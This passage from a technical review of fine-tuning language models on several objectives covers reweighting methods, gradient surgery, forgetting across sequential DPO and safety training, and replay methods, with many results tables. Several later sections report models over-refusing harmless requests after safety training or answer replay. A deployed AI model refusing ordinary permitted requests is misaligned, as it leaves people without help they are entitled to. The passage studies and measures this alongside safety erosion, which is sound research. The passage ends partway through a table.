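COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting, uses the law to adjust the weights during training. After each update, it measures how strongly an objective's reward varies with the push that training gives each answer, up or down. It keeps a running average of this covariance and compares it with a target that the developer has chosen. If the average is below the target,

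new weight = old weight × e^(0.05 · (target − average)).

Otherwise the weight stays the same. With a target of 0.40 and an average of 0.10, the weight grows by about 1.5% in one step. The weight never shrinks, though its share of the total can fall if other weights grow.

On the Qwen2.5 model in the table above, the results depended on the target for accuracy. A target of 0.15 gave a final accuracy of 0.351, no better than Linear's 0.358. A target of 0.40 gave 0.435, which closed a little under half the gap to the model trained on accuracy alone. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens.

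The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it could never reach a target of 0.40. COVER therefore raised the weight of accuracy at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%. With this target, COVER hardly reacts to interference, and a developer could get much the same effect by planning a steady increase in advance. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with a run that fixed the weights at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher on following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) and on conciseness (0.890 against 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

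On MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again with less concise programs. It couldn't keep the summaries from collapsing, because coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, before the weight had grown much. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the drop. In the one small Qwen3 run where Linear interfered, accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak with COVER, compared with 0.20 with Linear.

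### Why models differ

Lu and Jiang suggest that some models interfere because training stalls at a poor compromise before it finds answers that are good on every count. Write V for the average combined score and V* for its highest possible value. They look for a positive number μ such that

½ · |gradient of V|² ≥ μ · (V* − V).

When this inequality, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, holds, the gradient can't vanish while V is still well below its maximum, so training keeps moving. They derive

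μ = (1 / 2B) · ( p* / (1 − p*) · s* · γ − 2B·σ ),

where p* is the probability that the model already gives to the best answer, s* is that answer's score, and B is a limit on the size of any score. The numbers γ and σ describe how the parameters affect the output. γ is larger when the gradients of an answer's tokens reinforce each other.

However, μ is never positive under the proof's own assumptions. The proof requires every token's probability to stay below 1 − ε, and γ is proportional to ε. A smaller ε lets p* come closer to 1 but shrinks γ to match, so the first term in the brackets always stays below the second, and the inequality is true but guarantees nothing. Lu and Jiang also found that the quantities in γ require too much computation for real models, and a training method based on the idea brought no gains. Even a positive μ would ensure only that the combined score converges, which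 can happen while one objective falls.

The intuition is still plausible, and the constructed example supports it without relying on the theorem. When 10% of the model's answers were both short and correct, the model learned to give such answers and accuracy recovered. Without any such answers, training could only improve one objective by worsening the other. Before a joint run, a developer can check for this with little compute by sampling answers from the model and counting how many already meet every requirement.

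Qwen3 may also have avoided the conflict instead of resolving it. Qwen3-8B's answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650, which was still long enough to work through the problems, while those of the four other large models shrank to about 100.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Other methods act on the gradients directly. PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues call gradient surgery, changes two gradients only if their cosine is negative. It then removes from each the part that points against the other:

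g_A′ = g_A − ( (g_A · g_B) / |g_B|² ) · g_B,

and likewise for g_B with the roles exchanged. The model then trains on the sum of the changed gradients. With more than two objectives, the method repeats this for each pair in random order.

If g_A = (2, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), their dot product is −2, so they conflict. The formula changes g_A to (1, 1) and g_B to (0, 1), which changes their sum from (1, 1) to (1, 2). For a small step against the summed gradient, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its original gradient with the sum. With the original sum, that product is 2 for A and 0 for B, so B makes no progress. The new sum raises B's product to 1 and leaves A's at 2.

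Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. The second outcome can be poor. In the incompatible example from the first section, the target was x = 1 for one correction and x = −1 for the other. Anywhere between the two, the gradients are exactly opposed, so PCGrad removes both and the model stays where it started. Plain joint training would settle at the compromise set by the loss weights. Yu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice, because gradients from small batches are noisy and almost never exactly opposed.

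They also proved that a large PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as far as a plain step under roughly the conditions where they expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble. In their multi-task reinforcement learning experiments, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that a PCGrad step has no clear objective, which makes it hard to analyse beyond two tasks. PCGrad's results also depend on projecting in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right.

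### What the gradient cosine misses

PCGrad would have changed little in Lu and Jiang's experiments, because the cosines between the objectives' gradients stayed mostly at or above zero during joint training on three models and moved towards zero over time. Near-perpendicular gradients also occur in sequential DPO. By the usual test, these objectives didn't conflict, yet accuracy fell. The cosine can detect the kind of trade-off that the covariance law describes, since it is −1 in the two-answer example, but neither measure gave much warning in the mathematics runs.

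The cosine doesn't measure the gradients' sizes. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models with reinforcement learning on several tasks in equal proportions. In one mix of three mathematics tasks, simple arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of the other tasks, so the gradients themselves were up to 5.7 times as long. If two gradients are perpendicular, their cosine is 0, but if one is 5.7 times as long as the other, their average points only 10 degrees away from the longer one, and nearly all of the update serves that task.

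The large gradients didn't mean there was more to learn. Arithmetic showed the smallest gains in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks in proportion to their gradient size, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. They couldn't explain the differences in gradient size by reward or by the length of prompts and answers. An imbalance like this mainly slows the weaker task, so by itself it doesn't explain a score that rises and then falls.

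A single cosine for the whole model can also hide local conflicts. If the dot product of two gradients is 10 in one layer and −4 in another, the total is positive even though the gradients conflict in the second layer. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) found that conflicts between languages were concentrated in a few layers, and it proposes resolving them in small blocks of parameters. Modular gradient surgery similarly works on parts of the network.

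The same problem arises for single parameters. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 but push the second parameter in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports this in training on several phrasings of the same task. The cosines were consistently positive and fairly high, but the gradients still had opposite signs for many parameters.

Finally, gradients describe the training loss, but developers care about behaviour on new prompts. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained small networks, mostly on images. In one test, they trained a clothing classifier on half of a dataset, together with either the other half or the same images with scrambled labels. Adding the other half helped, and adding the scrambled labels hurt. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still more than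 a thousand times its final value. When they varied the accompanying tasks, greater gradient conflict was associated with worse optimisation but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new examples.

### Plain weighted sums

If conflicting gradients don't predict the result, methods that remove the conflict may bring little benefit. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, using models that translate from English into French and Chinese. They trained models with fixed weights, giving French between 10% and 90% of the data, and plotted the trade-off between the two languages. The results for PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods fell on the same curve, so a suitable fixed weight could match each of them. In most runs, the weights these methods computed barely changed during training.

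When Romanian, which had far less data, replaced Chinese, a fixed split of about 30% and 70% gave the best results on both languages. The elaborate methods chose nearly equal weights and did worse. They also had to compute a gradient for each task, which slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues got better results by using that time to train a larger model with fixed task weights.

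They suspect that earlier studies had not tuned their baselines enough. Switching among just three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed did. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for supervised and reinforcement learning. A plain sum of the losses, combined with standard ways of regularising and stabilising training, matched or beat the complex methods. Their analysis suggests that many of those methods work partly by regularising the network, which discourages it from fitting its training data too closely.

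Lu and Jiang's IFEval results extend the comparison to the fine-tuning of language models.

| Method | Helpfulness (word count) | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
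| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |

No method beat Linear on all three objectives. Most made a different trade-off between the objectives, and two failed outright. Smooth Tchebycheff produced one-token answers, and PAMA produced answers of the maximum length. In mathematics, the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods kept slightly more accuracy than COVER on one Qwen2.5 model, but their answers were three to four times as long. The exception is the small Qwen3 model, where equal fixed weights caused interference and most of the other methods avoided it. Lu and Jiang didn't try a range of fixed weights there, so a better choice might have avoided the interference too.

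How the rewards are added up also matters. A common version of GRPO sums each answer's rewards, subtracts the average for the prompt and divides by the spread. *GDPO* (2026) points out that this can erase useful differences. Suppose one of two answers to a prompt meets neither of two requirements and the other meets one. Their total rewards of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets both requirements, the totals are 0 and 2 but the results are the same, so meeting the extra requirement makes no difference. GDPO applies the calculation to each reward separately before adding them up, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. This needs no extra gradients, and with it the reward for correct answers kept improving throughout training.

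## How much of an earlier correction survives a later one?

Unlike the joint runs in the previous section, which kept every reward until the end, sequential training drops each correction from the loss when the next one begins. In experiments on such sequences, the model sometimes kept improving on the earlier requirement and sometimes started failing nearly half of its test cases.

### Four pairs of preferences

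Bhandari and colleagues used DPO with LoRA adapters to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference and then on another. They tried four pairs of preferences, each in both orders. Two of the pairs were helpfulness and harmlessness, one from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between answers, and the other from PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmlessness is easier to learn from PKU-SafeRLHF because many of its comparisons put a refusal next to a plainly unsafe answer. The other two pairs were verbosity (more detail counts as better) and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback.

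The tests use fixed pairs of answers that were not in the training data. A pair counts as correct if the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer is higher after training than in the original model. The original model scores 50% by definition, and a score below 50% means that training moved most pairs the wrong way.

| Data | First preference | Second preference | First, after its own stage | First, at the end | Second, before its own stage | Second, at the end |
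|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 73.5 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
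| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training undid two thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness, while helpfulness training undid a third of the earlier gain in harmlessness. In PKU-SafeRLHF, later training left harmlessness intact. In UltraFeedback, both preferences kept improving. They overlap so much that the second stage largely repeated the first, and honesty had already reached 84.3% before any honesty training.

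A model can also learn a correction less well when it comes second. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness reached 66.1% when the model learned it first and 57.8% when it came after harmlessness. Harmlessness reached 67.0% when learned first and 59.7% when learned second. This shortfall is about as large as the forgetting of the first correction, and a developer who measured only that forgetting would miss it.

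The HH-RLHF model did slightly better on both preferences when it was trained on harmlessness first. But the differences are about two points on 1,000 test pairs, and each order was run with a single random seed, so they are too small to show which order is better.

Bhandari and colleagues did not train any model on both preferences at once. Their results show how much is lost by adding a second correction, compared with making one correction alone, but not whether joint training would have avoided that loss. Two preferences that truly conflict would both fall short under any schedule. The models also wrote no answers in these tests, so a developer can't infer from a score of 55.4% how often the model would be unhelpful in use.

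### Changes that an average hides

When the PKU-SafeRLHF model learned helpfulness first, its helpfulness accuracy later fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, but its average margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23. A few large gains can outweigh many small losses in the average. For example, if four pairs start with margins of 0.5 and end at −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 5, the average rises to about 1.2 even though three of the pairs now fail.

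Bhandari and colleagues therefore also followed each pair separately. They subtracted the rejected answer's average log-probability per token from the preferred answer's and compared this margin before and after the second stage. During harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the margin improved for only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. With the order reversed, it improved for 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs.

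They also sorted the pairs into quarters by their margin after the first stage. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness pairs that the model ranked most confidently lost the most, 0.093 on average, while the least confident quarter hardly changed. In UltraFeedback, the most confident quarter gained the most. Some of the loss in HH-RLHF may be a statistical effect, because cases chosen for a high first score tend to score lower when measured again. Even so, later training may weaken a correction that looks firmly learned, and a developer should check individual test cases for changes as well as the average.

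### What near-zero gradient cosines rule out

Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that a second correction weakens the first by pushing the parameters in the opposite direction. At several points in the second stage, they computed the cosine between the current gradient and the gradient of the earlier preference. The averages for the eight runs were close to zero, between −0.007 and +0.028. The total change to the adapter in the second stage was also nearly perpendicular to the adapter that the first stage had produced.

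So the second stage did not simply reverse the first, and the two preferences did not conflict strongly across the adapter as a whole. Neither the cosine nor how far the adapters moved distinguished the pairs that interfered from those that helped each other. The cosine was about as close to zero in UltraFeedback as in HH-RLHF. The UltraFeedback adapters moved furthest, by 16% of their original length, and showed no forgetting, while the HelpSteer2 adapters moved about 5% and lost six to nine points of accuracy.

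The gradients may still oppose each other weakly. A gradient from a small batch is mostly noise. If the consistent part makes up a tenth of each gradient's length, the gradients of two exactly opposed preferences will have a cosine of only −0.01, and their effects can still add up over hundreds of updates. Bhandari and colleagues measured only the adapter's parameters, on one fixed batch from the earlier preference, and call their evidence suggestive. They think the more likely causes are drift, differences in the strength of the training signal, or the absence of the old data.

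A gradient also describes only the slope of the loss at the model's current weights. Once training has nearly completed a correction, that slope is close to zero in every direction, and the damage from later training depends on how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from that point.

### Safety tasks before and after other tasks

Ung and colleagues studied this in 2024 on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They paired three safety tasks with three capability tasks and trained the model on each pair in both orders. The safety tasks were ToxiGen, in which the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not; BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to expose social stereotypes; and SaFeRDialogues, which teaches the model to respond gracefully when someone objects to what it said. The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two tests of common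 sense. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on each task when that task came first.

| Capability task | Safety task | Lost by the capability task | Lost by the safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGen | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | −0.03 | 0.84 |
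| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGen | 9.29 | 38.05 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.37 | 13.52 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.00 | 4.36 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs. Capability tasks mostly survived, but CommonsenseQA was a clear exception, losing 16.87 points after BBQ.

The contrast looks smaller when scores are compared with guessing. CommonsenseQA 2.0 has only yes-or-no questions, so a guessing model gets about half of them right. A model trained on it scored about 61%, and further training on ToxiGen lowered that to 52%. In the opposite order, accuracy on ToxiGen, which also has two possible answers, fell from 91% to 53%. On each task, the model lost more than four fifths of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell by more points on ToxiGen mainly because it started further above chance.

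Performance on BBQ may be fragile because the correct answer to many of its questions is "can't tell", which has little to do with safety. These questions leave out the information needed to answer them. ARC questions always have an answer, so training on them may have taught the model to stop giving that response. A correction for invented facts would also teach the model to say when it can't tell, and later training on ordinary questions could weaken it in the same way.

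The losses were also uneven across demographic groups. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the loss for one group minus the overall loss, and it reached 10.09 points when the model was trained on CommonsenseQA 2.0 after ToxiGen. After each of the three capability tasks, the loss was largest for statements about Muslims. In BBQ, age and disability were always among the four categories, out of nine, with the largest losses. A developer who checks only the overall score after a later correction could miss that one group has lost much more protection than the others.

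### The curvature rule

To explain why some tasks are easier to forget, Ung and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss. Suppose training on task A has reached a minimum, and training on task B then changes the parameters by Δθ. The slope of A's loss is zero at the minimum, so the loss rises by about

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖².

H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. ρ(H) is the greatest curvature in any direction, and ‖Δθ‖ is the distance the parameters moved. A small move can therefore raise A's loss a lot only if that loss curves sharply in some direction.

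In the two-parameter example from the first section, correction A ended at (1, 0), and correction B then moved the model to (2, 1). The greatest curvature of A's loss is 1 and the squared distance is 2, so the loss can rise by at most half their product, which is 1. It rose by only 0.5, because half of the squared distance was along y, and A's loss doesn't change in that direction. A move to (1, 2) would have been longer, with a limit of 2, but would not have raised A's loss. The rule therefore gives only an upper limit on the damage, which fits the UltraFeedback adapters that moved far without forgetting anything.

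Ung and colleagues estimated the greatest curvature after training on each task, using 50 training examples. It was markedly higher for BBQ and ToxiGen than for the capability tasks, and lower for SaFeRDialogues, where the model forgot little. Across the six tasks, curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but with so few tasks, one unusual task could change that figure a good deal. Ung and colleagues suggest using curvature to choose the task order, which would put the task with the greatest curvature last.

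The distance term gives a developer another way to reduce forgetting, which is to lower the learning rate in the second stage. Higher rates in that stage caused more forgetting, as the rule would suggest, though a lower rate may also weaken the new correction. A higher learning rate in the first stage reduced later forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it for ToxiGen, perhaps because the model had not learned that task properly at the lowest rate.

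### Later work on longer sequences

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended this work to three stages and to models that already followed instructions and refused some harmful requests. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code, summaries of German texts and science questions, in all six orders. Harmful answers became more common in every run. Mistral gave harmful answers to 52.1% of harmful requests before this training and to 68.7% on average after all three tasks. Llama's share rose from 5.8% to 33.5%.

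Training Llama on science questions did much more damage when it came after other tasks. When Llama learned the science questions first, the share was 10.4% after that stage, but in the runs that ended with science questions, the final share averaged 47.7%. This is a problem for the trial-run method of choosing an order, which assumes that each task's effect stays constant.

Over-refusal also fell sharply in Llama, from 72.4% of a difficult set of harmless requests before training to 12.3% after the three tasks. The tasks seem to have made the model more likely to answer requests of every kind. A developer who tested only for over-refusal would have seen a large improvement and missed that harmful answers had become almost six times as common.

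### Supervised and on-policy training

DPO on fixed pairs and supervised fine-tuning both use answers that the model in training did not write. NVIDIA expected on-policy reinforcement learning to forget less, for reasons given in the earlier section on sequential training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a controlled comparison in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained models on one target task, then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model, and the reinforcement learning used GRPO. The tasks included Countdown, a number puzzle that tests arithmetic.

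| Model | Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
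| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting in every case. In a further test, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting from supervised training, but the model then scored lower on the target task, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each reward with the average for the prompt, learned more slowly but also forgot little. The remaining candidate was the source of the training answers. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Forgetting was mild or absent when the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and the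 researchers trained it on the correct ones. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every update.

They explain the result by treating the model's answers as a distribution with two humps, one for its old abilities and one for the new task. Supervised training penalises the model wherever the target answers are common and its own are rare, so it may take probability from the old hump to cover the new answers quickly. Reinforcement learning works only on answers the model already gives, so it can move the new hump and leave the old one alone. In a simulation, supervised training cut the overlap with the old hump by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. But when the model started with a single hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). Reinforcement learning's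 advantage may therefore depend on whether the model can already produce the new behaviour separately from the old.

These experiments taught skills in a single training stage. They support on-policy training as a way to limit damage, but they don't show how well a correction for flattery would survive a later one for making things up.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 trained models with their starting points on 12 sets of questions, mostly about knowledge and reasoning. Models trained to reason behaved similarly whether their developers had used supervised or reinforcement learning, so the researchers pooled the two groups. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but it was greater for knowledge and especially culture. Merging models did not reliably reduce it.

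Harmon and colleagues count how many questions change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. They then subtract the changes expected from guessing,

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, because 15% of the answers become wrong and 5% become right. Guessing accounts for 2% in each direction, which leaves 13% forgotten and 3% gained. The overall score would show only a ten-point fall.

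The two studies differ too much in design for one to refute the other. Chen and colleagues varied the training method and kept the target task the same, so their study is better evidence about what causes knowledge loss. Harmon and colleagues compared finished models whose developers had chosen their own data and settings, so their study is a better guide to how much knowledge models lose in a typical training pipeline.

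### Replaying a little of the old data

A little retraining can often restore lost behaviour. Ung and colleagues added a third stage that trained the model on the safety task again. With 5% of the original safety data, roughly a hundred examples, accuracy almost returned to its earlier level, and performance on the capability task fell only slightly. More data barely improved the result. Because this training came after the loss, the experiment doesn't show whether mixing old data into the second stage would have prevented it.

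A model can recover an earlier skill even without training on any old data. In *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues trained an agent in four stages and measured how accurately it answered questions by searching. Its accuracy was 45.2% after the search stage, fell to 14.6% after customer-service training, and rose to 33.5% after instruction training. The instruction stage included no search tasks, so customer-service training can't have erased the skill completely. They also tested whether later versions of the model would choose the same tokens in a text written by the version trained on mathematics. The choices hardly changed where that version had been confident, and most of the changes came at a small number of uncertain positions.

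Alssum, Itani and colleagues tested ways to prevent the loss in the first place. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resembled them. They then trained it on another task with one of several methods from continual learning, the study of how models learn tasks in sequence:

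- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some old prompts with the model's logits, the scores from which it computes token probabilities. During the new task, it penalises the squared difference between the current and the stored logits.
- A-GEM stores old examples and, when their gradient conflicts with the new one, removes the conflicting part of the new gradient, much as PCGrad does.
- Refresh Learning also replays old examples, but precedes each update with a small step that unlearns unimportant information.
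- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples. It penalises changes to the parameters that matter most to the old loss.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal representation of the new prompts close to that of the safety-trained model.
- MagMax merges the models from the two stages, keeping the larger change for each parameter.

The methods that stored examples kept 5 for every 100 examples in the new task. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, and the score on the new task.

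| Method | Harmful answers after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful answers after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

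Storing a few hundred examples prevented almost all of the forgetting but lowered mathematics scores by two or three points. With DER, storing just 50 examples kept harmful answers at 3.5% in a harder test, in which a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful. Like the curvature rule, EWC resists changes to the weights where the old loss is sensitive to them, but it protected safety poorly after mathematics training, and the model learned code badly.

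A-GEM changes only updates that oppose the old gradient, and it largely prevented the forgetting in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. They don't report the cosines, but opposing gradients probably mattered there, even if they made up a small part of each update. This is a reason for caution about the near-zero cosines that Bhandari and colleagues measured.

When a tenth of the new data was harmful, the share of harmful answers after training on mathematics rose to 16.6% with A-GEM but was 2.3% with DER. LwF's rates at this level were identical to its rates without harmful data on all three tasks tested, which may be an error. When a fifth of the data was harmful, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%.

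The model trained with DER also refused 14.4% of harmless requests after training on the partly harmful mathematics data, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues do not report the refusal rate before this stage, so DER may have preserved an existing tendency to refuse or added to it.

### Keeping old answers or old probabilities

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two things that replay can do. It can train the model again on stored safe answers, or it can match the logits that the original model gave for them, as DER does. Their loss was

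task loss + β × loss on the stored answers + α × squared difference from the stored logits,

with α and β set to 0 or 1. In each stage they mixed 5,000 new examples with 500 stored ones, of which 350 were harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts with helpful answers. The table averages three orders of the tasks and shows percentages. XSTest, like OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that sound unsafe.

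| Model and training | Harmful answers | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, stored answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, stored logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
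| Llama, stored answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, stored logits | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama, both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Matching the logits preserves the original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Replay that trains on stored answers is in effect a further correction, with its own side effects. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused five times as many harmless requests on OR-Bench as it had originally.

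If the earlier correction had worked, matching the logits protects it with few side effects. If it hadn't, the developer needs better answers to train on, and the mix of stored examples then matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in two of the orders on Mistral. Refusals on OR-Bench fell by 11 and 15 points, but harmful answers rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

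Scores on code, summaries and science questions were similar with every kind of replay, so they did not reveal the rise in over-refusal. An internal measurement was no more reliable. Earlier research had traced refusals largely to one direction in a model's internal activations, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far training turned it. On Mistral, matching the logits left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.98 to the original. Training on stored answers turned it further, to a cosine of 0.72, but the resulting model gave far fewer harmful answers.

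### Six preferences in a row

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested retention over a longer sequence of preferences in *LifeAlign*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn, covering instruction following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. After each task, they saved 20% of its data to a store and replayed examples from that store in later stages.

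Their method changes the DPO loss so that examples the model has already learned count for less. If r is the DPO margin multiplied by β, measured against the original model, the loss for a pair is

−(1 − σ(r))² · log σ(r).

The squared factor is 0.78 when r is −2, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, 0.25 when r is 0, and 0.014 when r is 2. A replayed pair therefore has little influence while the model still ranks it correctly by a clear margin, and its influence grows again if the model forgets it.

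After each stage, the method also edits the change that the stage made to the adapter. It keeps only the strongest patterns in that change, then halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and leaves the perpendicular part as it is. This limits interference with earlier corrections, but it may also discard some useful training, because a change along an earlier direction can strengthen the earlier correction.

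The table gives averages of three scores. Two measure how closely the wording matches reference answers, and the third is a language model's rating of quality.

| Method | Change on earlier tasks (backward transfer) | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| Gradient episodic memory | −11.90 | 25.93 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| Replay alone | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | 0.91 | 37.67 |
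| Separate model for each task | – | 36.94 |
| Joint training | – | 38.00 |

Replay alone closed almost two thirds of the gap between plain sequential training and joint training, and the full method closed nearly all of it. Most of the improvement over replay came from editing the adapter's changes, which alone raised the final quality rating from 49.1 to 55.6. The new loss alone raised it to 51.8, and the two together raised it to 57.4.

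The benefit also depends on the starting model. On Mistral, the simpler method, replay alone, scored 59.4 for quality, nearly the same as LifeAlign's 60.1. With either method, the model still got somewhat worse at earlier tasks.

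## Does correcting one behaviour change others?

When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on code, summaries and science, the training also changed which requests the model refused. Developers treat corrections as separate items in every schedule, whether they mix them, put them in order or combine them. If side effects like this one are common, a developer who plans three corrections may change a fourth behaviour without noticing.

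### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most familiar side effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured it in the same models before and after safety training. They started with versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that other developers had modified to refuse very little, then trained them on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The harmless data were either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

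The table shows percentages. SorryBench contains harmful requests, and the last three columns show how often the model refused harmless ones.

| Model and harmless data | Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | Hard part of OR-Bench | School mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 85.71 | 16.83 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3, general data | 1.36 | 99.85 | 95.75 | 99.1 |
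| Llama 3, matched data | 7.95 | 59.21 | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 90.67 | 10.39 | 0 | 0 |
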